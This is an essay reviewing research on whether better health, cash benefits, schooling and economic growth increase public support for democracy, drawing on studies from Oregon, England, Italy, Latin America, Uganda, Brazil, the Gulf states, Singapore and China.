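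Winning the lottery only gave people the chance to apply, and many didn't complete the application or didn't qualify, so winning raised the share of people with Medicaid by only about 25 percentage points. Baicker and Finkelstein therefore scaled up the difference in turnout between winners and losers to estimate the effect of having Medicaid. Medicaid raised turnout in the November 2008 presidential election by about 7% (not percentage points). The rise was 18% among men and 10% in counties that leaned Democratic. They found no increase in later elections through the November 2010 midterms.

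The timing makes it unlikely that better health produced the extra votes. The state drew the last names only weeks before the 2008 election. About two years after the lottery, a later part of the experiment found that Medicaid had reduced the share of people with signs of depression by about nine percentage points but had not significantly improved blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. By then the effect on voting had disappeared. A simpler explanation is that people registered to vote when they applied for Medicaid. Federal law requires offices that handle Medicaid applications to offer voter registration, and there is some evidence that the extra voters were newly registered. People may also have voted out of gratitude to the state or because they felt they had a stake in the election.

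This is the only one of these studies in which the benefit was randomly assigned, but it measured turnout rather than support for democracy. Because the ballot is secret, the records can't show whether the new voters chose candidates who respected democratic rules.

### When a surgery or hospital closes

Much of the remaining evidence concerns people who lost services. In England, nearly 1,700 general practices, the local surgeries through which people reach the National Health Service, closed between 2013 and 2023, almost a quarter of the total. In *Public Service Delivery and Support for the Populist Right*, Dickson, Hobolt and colleagues compared people living near a closure with people whose local practice had not closed, before and after the closure. Closures also made care worse at neighbouring practices, which had to absorb the patients. The share of patients at those practices who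 rated their overall experience "very good" fell by about 3 to 5% over the following five years.

A closure raised the share of people intending to vote for a populist right party, such as UKIP or Reform UK, by about 1 percentage point in a survey of nearly 50,000 households. In a smaller survey that located people less precisely, the increase was 2 to 4 points. People affected by closures and those unaffected had followed similar trends beforehand. Dickson and colleagues expected that some voters might turn to Labour, the opposition party most associated with the health service, but they found virtually no movement towards it. The effect was stronger where more migrants had registered with local practices, which suggests that some voters blamed immigration for the strain.

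The national effect would be small. Closures between 2013 and 2020 affected more than six million patients, or just over one person in ten in England. If each closure moved local opinion by 1 to 4 points, populist right parties would have gained roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points nationally. Imperial College London's *Poorer health linked to more votes for Reform UK in England* reports that areas in poor health voted more heavily for Reform UK in 2024, but those areas differ from healthier ones in many other ways, and the sick people in them were not necessarily the ones who voted for Reform.

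Italian research points the same way but has weaker designs. *Geographies of discontent* (Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues, 2024) examines a 2010 law that made small municipalities run ten services jointly, including waste collection, local police and public registries. The list did not include hospitals or family doctors, so the study is about public services in general. Across 7,964 municipalities, the far-right vote rose by 1.5 percentage points more where the law applied than elsewhere, from an average of 17.6%. But municipalities above and below the population threshold had similar earlier trends only in mountain areas, where the increase was 0.9 points, so the smaller figure is more believable.

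Fregoni and Leonardi (2024), in *A map of discontent*, studied how the closure of small Italian hospitals in the 2010s affected populist voting. They estimate that a 1% increase in the distance to the nearest hospital, about 142 metres, raised the populist share of the vote by 0.76%. In remote areas the average distance grew by 28% between 2008 and 2018. If the 0.76% is a proportional change, this alone would have raised a populist share of 30% to about 36%, which is a lot for one service. They treat the closures as unrelated to other causes of populist voting, but governments closed hospitals because they were small, and small hospitals tend to be in shrinking, ageing places where voters may have been turning to populists anyway.

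Party choice is a weak measure of support for democracy. Populist right parties in England and Italy compete in elections, and many of their voters say they want ordinary people to have more influence. In Italy, Cremaschi and colleagues found that the 2010 law increased concern about immigration but not distrust of politicians, and did not clearly change turnout. The law's effect on voting looks more like a dispute over who should receive public services than a loss of faith in elections. These studies also don't show what happens when services improve. People who turn to a protest party when their GP surgery closes may not leave it when an AI system gives them a faster diagnosis.

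### Are happier people less drawn to strongmen?

Amodei's claim that well-being and mental health are negatively correlated with support for authoritarian leaders is about individuals. Some evidence on physical health is closely related. *Health: A Political Choice* reports on a 2024 study by Nolan Kavanagh and Anil Menon, who used the European Social Survey. They found lower turnout among less healthy people, and those who did vote chose populist right parties more often than healthier voters did.

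For mental health, the best-known pattern links greater well-being to less support for democracy, if one assumes that conservatives are closer to authoritarianism. In the US General Social Survey, the share of people who say they are "very happy" has been about ten percentage points higher among conservatives than among liberals in almost every round since 1972, according to American Affairs' *How to Understand the Well-Being Gap between Liberals and Conservatives*. Liberals are about twice as likely to report a diagnosis of mental illness. Depression began to rise among liberal teenagers around 2012, and rose later and less among conservative teenagers. The happiness gap is not unique to the United States. Olga Stavrova and Maike Luhmann found liberals happier than conservatives in only 5 of 92 countries.

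Researchers disagree about the reasons. Conservatives are more likely to be religious and married, and both are associated with greater happiness. Liberals follow politics more closely, which can worsen mood, and they are more likely to seek a diagnosis for mild symptoms, which would exaggerate the gap in reported illness. Genes may influence both politics and temperament. American Affairs also cites evidence that people who were healthier as children are more likely to become conservative adults. If that link is causal, better childhood health would move some people to the right, with no obvious effect on their commitment to elections.

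But ideology is a poor measure of commitment to democracy. In these surveys, "liberal" and "conservative" summarize opinions on matters such as taxes, abortion and immigration. Someone can want lower taxes and stricter abortion laws and still insist that a president who loses an election must leave office. Many left-wing Venezuelans backed Hugo Chávez while he brought the courts under his control. So the depression gap does not refute Amodei, but it shows that mental health and political views can be related in ways his sentence leaves out.

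Life satisfaction is more clearly linked to approval of whoever governs than to support for democracy. George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020), a study of European elections since the 1970s, found that governing parties win more votes when people are more satisfied with their lives. Giving incumbents credit in this way isn't specific to democracies, so in an autocracy the same contentment could make people more willing to put up with the ruler.

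The Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 fit this. Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate both their present lives and their prospects highly. In Tunisia the share who were thriving fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010, and in Egypt it fell by more than half between 2005 and 2010, although both economies were growing. People in both countries demanded political change after their lives had come to feel worse, and mass protests removed both presidents. Two cases can't establish a cause, and life satisfaction has fallen in other countries without an uprising. The fall in satisfaction also doesn't seem to have created the wish for democracy, because large majorities in most Arab countries surveyed in the years before the uprisings already said that democracy was the best system.

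### Treating depression

If depression makes people more authoritarian, treating it should make them less so. Two small studies have tested this with psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in magic mushrooms. The first, *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018), followed seven patients who took it after their depression had resisted other treatments. A week after taking it, their average score on a five-question scale of authoritarian attitudes, which runs from 1 (least authoritarian) to 5 (most), had fallen from 2.89 to 2.43.

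The result was fragile. Everyone knew who had received the drug, and the comparison group was seven healthy people who received nothing. Lyons and Carhart-Harris also tested only for a decrease, which gave a p-value of 0.039. The usual test, for a change in either direction, would give about 0.08. They called it premature to infer causation from so small a study.

The larger follow-up, *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026), found no effect. It used the same five questions in three studies. In one, 59 patients with moderate to severe depression were randomly assigned to either two full doses of psilocybin or six weeks of escitalopram, a common antidepressant, with psychological support in both cases.

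| Group | People | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 7 | 2.89 | 2.43 | Lyons and Carhart-Harris |
| Depressed patients, psilocybin | 30 | 2.24 | 2.21 | Simonsson and colleagues |
| Depressed patients, escitalopram | 29 | 2.18 | 2.12 | Simonsson and colleagues |
| Healthy volunteers, psilocybin | 28 | 2.09 | 1.96 | Simonsson and colleagues |
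| People who took psychedelics on their own initiative | 269 | 1.87 | 1.79 | Simonsson and colleagues |

None of the changes in the later studies was statistically significant. The patients' political attitudes hardly changed, even though their depression eased. According to the trial's main report in 2021, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by about 8 points with psilocybin and 6 with escitalopram. The patients had not been unusually authoritarian to start with. Before treatment they averaged 2.21 on authoritarianism, compared with 2.11 among the healthy volunteers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

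This is the nearest thing to a direct test of Amodei's claim about mental health, but it has serious limits. Only one of the five questions, on whether the government should allow public meetings to protest against it, concerns a democratic right. The others are about respect for tradition, tougher sentences, obedience at school and obeying laws that are wrong. The patients' scores were already low, so they had less room to fall. No group went untreated, so random assignment can show whether one drug changed attitudes more than the other, but not whether recovery changed them. Psychedelics are also an unusual case because they may make people more open to whatever ideas surround them. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* warns against drawing broad political conclusions from underpowered studies of these drugs, and that warning applies to null results too.

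Researchers do not appear to have asked patients in any published trial of a treatment for mental illness whether they prefer democracy to the alternatives. The psilocybin trial was also too small to detect a realistic effect. Across both groups of patients, the average change was a fall of 0.045 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.15 to a rise of 0.06. The largest fall in that range is about 0.2 standard deviations (SD), several times the 0.05 SD that would be plausible for a year of schooling. A trial comparing treated with untreated patients would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, and about 6,300 in each group for 0.05 SD.

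## When living standards rise, does democracy get the credit?

When people's lives improve, they may credit the party in office, the democratic system, their own efforts or nobody. Incumbent credit, meaning approval of the ruler or party in office, is different from support for democracy. An autocrat can earn it as easily as an elected prime minister, and voters who reward a government for a new clinic do not necessarily become more attached to elections.

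*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people who have lived longer under democracy support it more, but only if their democracy performed well. Acemoglu also co-wrote *Income and Democracy*, but the newer paper is about what individuals want.

### Counting years under democracy

The main results come from 343,115 people in 107 countries who answered the World Values Survey or its European counterpart between 1994 and 2018. Interviewers asked how good it would be to have a democratic system, a strong leader who doesn't bother with parliament and elections, army rule, or decisions made by experts instead of the government. People score higher for approving of democracy and for rejecting each of the other three.

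Acemoglu and colleagues counted how many years of democracy each person had experienced since turning six, roughly when school begins:

exposure = D(year the person turned six) + … + D(year of the interview),

where D is 1 if the country was a democracy that year and 0 if it was not. Starting the count at birth or at 18 gives very similar results.

The analysis removes the average differences between countries, ages, birth years and interview years. Without this step, comparing people with high and low exposure would be misleading, because older people have lived through more years of everything and long-standing democracies differ from other countries in many ways. In an invented example, two neighbouring countries hold surveys in 2010. The first has been a democracy since 1980 and the second since 1990. An 18-year-old in either country has had about 12 years of democracy since turning six.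 A 50-year-old has had about 30 years in the first country but only 20 in the second. If democracy builds support, 50-year-olds' support should be higher relative to 18-year-olds' in the first country than in the second. This pattern can't come from lasting differences between the countries, which affect both age groups, or from the usual effects of ageing, which occur in both countries.

In the real data, ten more years of democracy raise support by about 4% of a standard deviation (SD), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 6%. This is a small effect. People who completed secondary school score about 20% of an SD higher than people who did not, a gap that would take about 50 years of democracy to match. If 64% of people initially preferred democracy, ten more years would raise the share to between 65% and 66%.

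The effect does not depend much on how old a person was during those years. A decade of democracy in middle age seems to count about as much as one in adolescence, so attitudes could change faster than Inglehart and Welzel's theory of generational change suggests.

The result is weakest for the question closest to Amodei's phrase "support for authoritarian leaders". One SD more exposure, or roughly 17 years, raises opposition to a strong leader by 0.031 SD, with a standard error of 0.019. That is less than half the effect on the combined score, and it could be due to chance. In other surveys, the effects are larger in 14 Asian countries, but in 19 Latin American countries, longer exposure has no clear effect on whether people call democracy preferable to other systems.

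### Good years and bad years

To test whether performance matters, Acemoglu and colleagues divided each person's years since the age of six into successful and unsuccessful years of democracy and of autocracy. These four counts always add up to the person's age minus six, so the regression omits years of successful autocracy and compares the other three with them. The table gives the change in support, in SDs, when each kind of exposure rises by one SD, with standard errors in brackets.

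| What makes a year successful | Successful democracy | Unsuccessful democracy | Unsuccessful autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth outside roughly the worst quarter of years | 0.069 (0.020) | −0.031 (0.021) | −0.005 (0.014) |
| Corruption below the median | 0.096 (0.022) | −0.021 (0.032) | 0.014 (0.021) |
| No armed conflict inside the country involving the government | 0.086 (0.020) | 0.033 (0.022) | 0.017 (0.028) |
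| Public spending not unusually low as a share of the economy | 0.136 (0.030) | 0.019 (0.010) | 0.009 (0.017) |

Ten more years of successful democracy raise support by 4% of a standard deviation when success is measured by growth and by 8% when it is measured by public spending. The other two definitions give results in between. Years of unsuccessful democracy do not detectably raise support under any of the four definitions. People with more experience of successful democracy are also more likely to reject the statement that the economy runs badly in a democracy, which suggests they have learned from experience what democracy can deliver.

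Successful autocracies gained no measurable support from their success. If success made people fonder of autocracy, those who had lived under failing autocracies would support democracy more than those who had lived under successful ones, and the numbers in the last column would be clearly positive. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may already have settled views about autocracies or expect less of them, or that autocracies may hide their failures. Some people in autocracies may also hide their views from interviewers. But growth does help rulers stay in power, as Treisman found, and it could do so without making anyone prefer autocracy in principle.

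The growth result suggests that democracies benefit from avoiding slumps, but it doesn't show that booms build support. Acemoglu and colleagues count a year as successful if growth was no more than one SD below the average for all countries and years, so a democracy growing at 3% and one growing at 10% both qualify. They also tried other cut-offs, such as counting a year as a failure only if the economy shrank, but these still separate bad years from ordinary ones. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether the very fast growth that Amodei hopes for in poor countries would raise support further.

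The result for public spending is the largest and the most relevant to health and education, but it covers only 64 countries. It also measures how much governments spend rather than what people receive, so a government that provided better medical care at lower cost could look less successful.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

The method assumes that support in each age group would have followed parallel trends across countries if exposure to democracy had not differed. Suppose older and younger Spaniards were drifting apart politically because the young were leaving the Church, while no such gap was opening in Sweden. The estimated effect of democracy could then include the effect of religious change.

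Acemoglu and colleagues looked for such trends by counting the years of democracy in the decade before each person was born. People didn't live through those years, so a link with their support for democracy would suggest that some longer trend was responsible. They found no such link, which also suggests that people don't simply inherit support for democracy from their parents. They also examined 24 attitudes that have little to do with politics, such as whether marriage is outdated and whether people would object to neighbours of a different race. Longer exposure to democracy was almost entirely unrelated to these attitudes, so it doesn't seem to reflect a general social change.

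The same checks are less reassuring when the researchers separate good years from bad ones. Of 432 estimates that should have shown no effect, 49 were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about 22. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the large number of tests, and the significant results disappear when they apply a standard correction. But the number of tests accounts for only about 22 significant results, less than half of those found. Many of the tests overlap, so a few chance patterns could appear repeatedly. Small differences in trends between countries could also be responsible.

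In a separate test, Acemoglu and colleagues studied immigrants who had moved to one of 17 western European democracies at age 12 or older. Their exposure to successful democracy before emigrating depended on their home country's history and their age when they left. They now live where it is safe to criticize or praise any form of government, so fear is less likely to distort their answers. Those who had lived under a successful democracy before emigrating tended to support democracy more, although only about half of these estimates are statistically significant.

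The paper attributes support for democracy to experience of a working democracy rather than to income or education. The results don't fully separate these explanations, because the main analysis adjusts for sex and town size but not for schooling or income, and people who grow up in a successful democracy may get more of both.

### When democracy expands

Democratization can also reduce support for democracy. The political scientist Christopher Claassen argued in 2020 that this support works like a thermostat. As *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* summarizes his argument, the public turns against democracy when it expands and rallies to it when it comes under attack.

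Claassen combined surveys from 135 countries into yearly estimates of each country's support for democracy, covering up to 30 years. Support tended to fall soon after a country became more democratic, and he found no reliable sign that it recovered as people got used to the change. The fall followed stronger checks on the government and better protection of individual rights, not freer elections. These checks and rights limit what majorities can do, and sometimes protect minorities whom many voters dislike.

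This and the finding that democracies build their own support could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If a reform made everyone in a country slightly and equally less keen on democracy, the gap between its 50-year-olds and 18-year-olds would stay the same, so comparing age groups would miss the fall. A new democracy might lose support in its first few years while the people who had lived under it longest remained its strongest supporters.

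The two sides do disagree about Venezuela. Acemoglu and colleagues use it as an example of support declining as democracy collapsed, while Claassen's estimates show support rising after Hugo Chávez took office and began to dismantle democratic institutions. They used different collections of surveys, and disagreements like this show how much the results depend on which questions a researcher includes. Claassen had to combine dozens of differently worded questions. He later corrected some errors in the data and got similar results, but *Revisiting the evidence* asks whether the pattern comes from the public or from the researcher's choices.

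In Senegal, education clearly raised support for democratic institutions only while President Wade was threatening them, which fits the thermostat idea. If support does respond to threats this way, it may be highest where democracy is in trouble, and it may fall partly because people feel safe.

### Cash payments and the party in office

Cause and effect are easier to establish when some households receive a benefit and others don't. In Uruguay, a programme called PANES made monthly payments to poor households for about two and a half years. Households qualified if their score on an official assessment fell on one side of a cut-off. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households just either side of it. Those that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one. The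 effect continued after the payments ended, so recipients weren't just trying to protect their income. Manacorda and colleagues think that voters who knew little about politicians used the programme to judge them.

This effect is large, but people credited the incumbent government. They were comparing two elected governments and could prefer either one without changing their minds about democracy.

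In Mexico, the evidence that voters reward incumbents for social programmes has weakened. The Progresa programme gave cash to poor rural families, and the government randomly chose which villages would receive it first. Ana De La O reported in 2013 that the programme had raised turnout by 7% and the governing party's share of the vote by 9%. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera reanalysed the experiment in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020) and found no effect on either. The original results disappeared once they corrected errors in how the data matched villages to election returns. They also found that a large health policy experiment in Mexico had little electoral effect.

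One possible reason is that politicians had no control over who received the benefits. Voters may not reward a party for obeying a law that its rivals also supported. *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, a later study by Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, found that the programme had no effect on the presidential elections of 2000 and 2012, and a negative effect in 2006. But Mexico may be an exception. *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* cites a 2021 review by Araújo which found that such programmes generally help incumbents.

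How people react to a benefit can also depend on how they think they compare with others. In Pakistan, Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Mo combined the eligibility cut-off for a national cash-transfer programme with a survey experiment that made some people feel relatively poor. Among people who felt relatively poor, those who received transfers became more supportive of the political system and its leaders, while those who missed out became less supportive, and the loss was larger than the gain. The money had little lasting effect on support among people who did not feel relatively poor.

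If the same is true elsewhere, a benefit that visibly reaches some people before others could lower overall political support for a time, even if it makes nobody worse off. But Kosec and Mo combine approval of leaders and approval of institutions in one measure, so their study doesn't show how many of the disappointed would prefer a strongman to elections.

### Independence from patrons

Many poor people depend on local politicians for medicine, water or a job, and give political support in return, an exchange called clientelism. A benefit that makes people less dependent could weaken clientelism, and two experiments suggest that the party in office can lose votes as a result.

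*Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) studies a government programme that gave groups of young people in northern Uganda grants to learn a trade and buy tools. The government chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random, and each member received about $380 on average, roughly a year's income. Four years later, recipients were earning 38% more than members of the other groups. President Yoweri Museveni had been in power since 1986, and his party used public money and jobs to keep its supporters loyal. The researchers expected the grants to win votes for the party.

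Instead, the grants helped the opposition. In the comparison group, 88% said they had voted for Museveni in 2011, four points more than among recipients. The share who had worked to elect an opposition candidate rose from 4% to about 7%. In districts where a councillor from the ruling party was running again, support for that councillor fell by 12.5 points, from 65%.

The grants changed what people did more than which party they said they liked. The share who would vote for the opposition "tomorrow" rose by only one percentage point. Blattman and colleagues suggest that some people had preferred the opposition all along, and that a better income let them act on that preference without worrying about losing favours. Support for the opposition was higher among people with higher incomes, and the rise in income seemed to account for about a quarter of the programme's effect on that support.

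There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The researchers did not choose political behaviour as a main outcome in advance, and the fall in Museveni's vote is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The results are also sensitive to assumptions about the people they couldn't find for the final interview. Recipients were no less likely than others to have a patron. About a third of people credited the programme mainly to foreign donors such as the World Bank, which could explain why the government gained no support, but not why the opposition did better. The published version, Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), describes the increase in opposition support as slight and suggests that time in the groups may have changed members' politics.

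An experiment in drought-prone north-eastern Brazil provides stronger evidence. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues worked with a charity that built water tanks for poor rural households. Each tank could store up to 16,000 litres of rain or trucked water for use in dry months. The researchers randomly chose which neighbourhoods would receive tanks, covering 1,308 households in 40 municipalities. Politicians had no say in the choice, and the charity didn't tell households that the government was responsible.

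Many people in the region turn to local politicians for help, especially during a drought. In 2012, an election year, about one person in five asked a candidate for a private benefit. A third of these requests were for health care and a quarter were for water. The tanks reduced the share of people making requests by 3 percentage points, or 17%. Among people who probably had an ongoing relationship with a politician, it fell by 10.9 points, or 38%. Requests fell even when Bobonis and colleagues left out those for water, so the drop wasn't only because people no longer needed to ask for it.

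The tanks also reduced the vote for sitting mayors. Ballots in Brazil are secret, but officials publish the results for each electronic voting machine. Bobonis and colleagues compared machines at the same polling station that, by chance, served different numbers of people due to receive tanks. They estimate that the offer of a tank made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. This estimate is less direct than the one for requests, because each machine recorded the votes of about 260 people, only a few of whom were in the experiment. In a reply to a 2023 comment on their work, Bobonis and colleagues noted that other researchers had reproduced the results.

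Households with better access to water also did better on measures of hunger, depression and self-reported health. Mayors did not benefit politically from these improvements, whereas the government in Uruguay did benefit from its cash payments. One difference is that Uruguayans knew who was paying them, while the Brazilian tanks came from a charity and replaced water that politicians had been supplying. The Ugandan grants did come from the government, but they were one-off payments that it could not take back. Three countries are too few to show that these differences decide who gains politically, especially since the effect in Uruguay outlasted the payments.

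Neither the Ugandan nor the Brazilian study asked people whether they preferred democracy to the alternatives, and voters who are free to oppose the mayor may have wanted that freedom for years. But clientelism makes elections less useful to voters, since politicians who can buy support with medicine have less reason to improve the local clinic. Weakening clientelism could therefore help a democracy perform better, and the evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that support for democracy would then grow slowly as people lived with the results. In an autocracy, the same independence among voters would threaten the ruler, giving him reason to keep new benefits under his party's control.

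## Why do some rich, well-educated countries remain autocracies?

In Singapore, the Gulf monarchies and increasingly China, people have grown healthier, richer and better educated without gaining the power to vote their rulers out. South Korea and Taiwan also developed under dictatorships, but both began to democratize in 1987.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Average schooling of adults | Liberal democracy score, 2025 |
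|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $111,000 | 84 | 12 years | 0.36 |
| United Arab Emirates | $71,000 | 83 | 13 years | 0.08 |
| China | $22,000 | 78 | 8 years | 0.04 |
| South Korea | $50,000 | 84 | 13 years | 0.74 |
| Taiwan | $70,000 | 80 | 12 years | 0.70 |

The first three columns give approximate figures for 2023, with incomes adjusted for local prices. The scores come from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). They run from 0 to 1 and combine the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on the government.

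The other Gulf monarchies score between 0.05 (Saudi Arabia) and 0.14 (Oman). Income per person is about $50,000 in Saudi Arabia and over $100,000 in Qatar. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so national averages there mostly reflect people who could not vote even if these countries became democracies.

China is poorer but has risen quickly. Its score on the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)'s Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and schooling, reached 0.813 in 2025. *China enters very high human development group* (Shen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, calls China the first country to climb from the "low" group to the "very high" one. The world average rose by only 0.001 that year, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). China is already richer than South Korea or Taiwan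 was in 1987, though its adults have only about as much schooling as South Koreans had then.

Singapore is a much milder autocracy. Opposition parties compete in its elections, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and in 2025 it won 87 of the 97 elected seats with about 66% of the vote. The V-Dem Institute gives Singapore 0.77 for civil liberties and limits on the government, about the same as the United States (0.75). But it gives Singapore only 0.43 for electoral democracy, slightly less than Malawi (0.46), one of the world's poorest countries. UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) lists Singapore among the countries V-Dem classes as autocracies. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators warn that the lines between its categories are arbitrary, but Singapore's low electoral score doesn't depend on where those lines fall.

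Rich autocracies are still unusual. In UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), seven of the top eight places are democracies, all with V-Dem scores of at least 0.72. The exception is Hong Kong, which is under Chinese rule and scores 0.14, although its life expectancy is 85.5 years and its adults average 12.4 years of schooling.

These scores can't show whether development failed to make people want democracy or whether rulers ignored what people wanted.

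### Oil money

The Gulf monarchies are rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He suggested that rulers with oil money can tax lightly and spend generously, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and that they can afford large security forces. He also suggested that oil can make a country rich without moving its people into factories, offices and schools.

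If the last reason is right, the Gulf is a poor test of modernization theory, because the money arrived without the social changes that are supposed to matter. That described the Gulf well in the 1970s, but it is less convincing now that adults in the Emirates have more schooling than adults in Singapore.

Events in 2011 fit the other two reasons. As protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. Bahrain, which has far less oil, faced the largest uprising in the Gulf, and its king put it down with help from Saudi and Emirati forces. But Bahrain's Sunni monarchy also rules a largely Shia population, so a shortage of oil money is only one possible cause.

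Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged Ross in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing oil exporters with other countries is misleading because many exporters were autocracies before anyone found oil there. They assembled data going back to 1800 and tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. The countries generally did not, and some tests suggested a small move towards democracy.

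Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the whole period obscures a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalized the industry and took the money themselves. In Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil begins to hold back democracy at about that time.

Comparing a country with itself over time can also miss any political harm from oil if the country was already autocratic. Saudi Arabia's democracy score was near zero before the oil boom and could not fall much further, so decades of rising oil income appear to have done no political harm. Benhabib and colleagues found the reverse problem with Spain, whose score could not rise above the maximum. Oil may have kept the Saudi monarchy from falling or reforming, but the data can't show what would have happened without it. Haber and Menaldo tried to estimate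 this by comparing oil states with countries in the same region that had little oil. Their estimate depends on whether, for example, Jordan is a good guide to what Saudi Arabia would have become.

Oil wealth doesn't fully determine a country's politics either. Kuwait's elected parliament questioned ministers and obstructed governments for decades, until the emir suspended it in 2024.

Rentier income can't explain the other two cases, since Singapore has no oil and China's government gets most of its revenue from taxes. But the argument applies to any large income a state can collect without taxing work, which might one day include revenue from AI.

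### A middle class on the state payroll

Modernization theory predicts that a growing middle class will demand political rights. Bryn Rosenfeld argues in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) that this depends on who employs the middle class. A doctor in a state hospital or an engineer in a state company can lose their career for joining the opposition, and may also fear that a democratic government would cut their job.

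Rosenfeld compared the job histories of people in 27 post-communist countries with their support for democracy itself, which few studies in this field examine. Those who had worked for the state under an autocracy supported democracy less, especially if they were middle-class professionals. Middle-class Russians with state jobs were also less likely than those in private firms to join the 2011 and 2012 protests against electoral fraud.

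People who already like the regime, or who dislike risk, may be more likely to choose government work. Rosenfeld tested for this and concluded that it did not explain the results. But nobody assigned the jobs at random, so some doubt remains.

The explanation fits Kuwait and Qatar very well, because most working citizens there have government jobs. It also fits South Korea, where office workers from private companies joined the protests of 1987, and Taiwan, where thousands of small family firms did not depend on the ruling party.

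China fits this explanation less well. Its state employs millions of professionals, but private firms provide most urban jobs. The owners of those firms still need officials' goodwill for loans and permits, so they may be almost as cautious as state employees. Singaporeans depend on the state mainly for housing. About four in five residents live in flats built by a government agency, and in the 1990s the ruling party told voters that districts supporting it would be renovated first. These are real forms of dependence, but Rosenfeld studied employment, and an explanation that covers wages, permits and flats becomes hard to disprove.

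### Earning loyalty by delivering

A third explanation is that people in these countries accept their rulers because those rulers have made life better. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy. It resembles incumbent credit, except that people also approve of the regime as a whole.

Economic performance may affect how popular autocratic rulers are, but they have other means of staying in power when it weakens. Singapore's economy shrank by about 4% in 2020, and the ruling party's share of the vote fell to 61%, from 70% five years earlier. The party still won 83 of 93 seats, and its vote share had partly recovered by 2025. China's growth has slowed from around 10% a year in the 2000s to around 5%, without any visible threat to the Communist Party.

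Performance legitimacy can be consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that successful autocracies gained no measurable support, because the finding concerns attitudes to forms of government in general. A Singaporean may vote for the ruling party because the trains run well and still think that free elections are the best way to choose a government.

Darrel Robinson used education reforms as natural experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Don't be late for school again* (2019), and found that higher education under an autocracy weakens support for authoritarian rule, but that a strong economy reduces this effect. Growth may keep graduates content while it lasts, without giving them a lasting preference for autocracy. That would reconcile Robinson's result with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues. An autocracy that expanded its universities and then stopped growing would be in the most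 danger.

### What more schooling did in China

China's rulers need educated workers for economic growth, but educated people may question how the country is run. De Vera and colleagues call this the "autocrat's dilemma". They studied China's 1986 schooling law and found that more schooling made people more worried about corruption and less tolerant of inequality.

Each additional year of school lowered satisfaction with the government's work in nine areas, including medical care, schools, crime and fair law enforcement, by 0.21 standard deviations. This was the largest political effect, three to four times the effects on views of corruption and inequality. It is a serious problem for performance legitimacy, because schooling is one of the state's main achievements and the people who benefited from it became less satisfied with the state's performance.

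The size of these effects is uncertain. When De Vera and colleagues allowed for a steady trend in attitudes from one birth year to the next, the estimates for inequality and corruption stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. The change may also pass to the next generation. Children whose mothers were subject to the law had less faith in the official account of how people succeed, but there was no such difference among children whose fathers were subject to it.

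University seems to have had a different effect. In June 1999, the government announced 520,000 extra university places, only weeks before that year's entrance exams. A high-school graduate's chance of entering college rose from 34% to 56% in a year. In *Are College Graduates Agents of Change?*, Yuhua Wang (2017) used a 2008 national survey to compare people born from 1982 to 1984, who could benefit from the expansion, with those born from 1979 to 1981, who were mostly too old.

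In China, college made little difference to how strongly people wanted democratic rights such as voting, free expression and criticizing the government. College-educated people were more active in public life, but in safe ways, such as collecting donations or discussing politics online. They were no more likely to sign petitions or protest. They were also an estimated 22% more likely to belong to the Communist Party and 87% more likely to belong to its Youth League. Yuhua Wang concludes that the party recruits educated people and steers them towards harmless activities.

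The Youth League figure is less reliable than the others. The League is for people aged 14 to 28, and at the time of the survey the younger group were about 24 to 26 and the older group about 27 to 29, so some of the older group were already too old to belong. The party result doesn't have this problem, but it was weaker when Yuhua Wang compared the two groups directly instead of estimating the effect of a degree. The study used only six birth years from a survey of about 4,000 adults, so it could also have missed a modest increase in democratic values.

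Suen Wang (2022), in *Gender Equality without Democracy?*, used several national surveys to study the same expansion. Higher education reduced "specific" support for the authoritarian system, which depends on people's opinion of recent policies, but did not change "diffuse" support, a longer-lasting attachment to authority. The 1986 law had a similar effect, and there is no good evidence in either case that people came to prefer another system.

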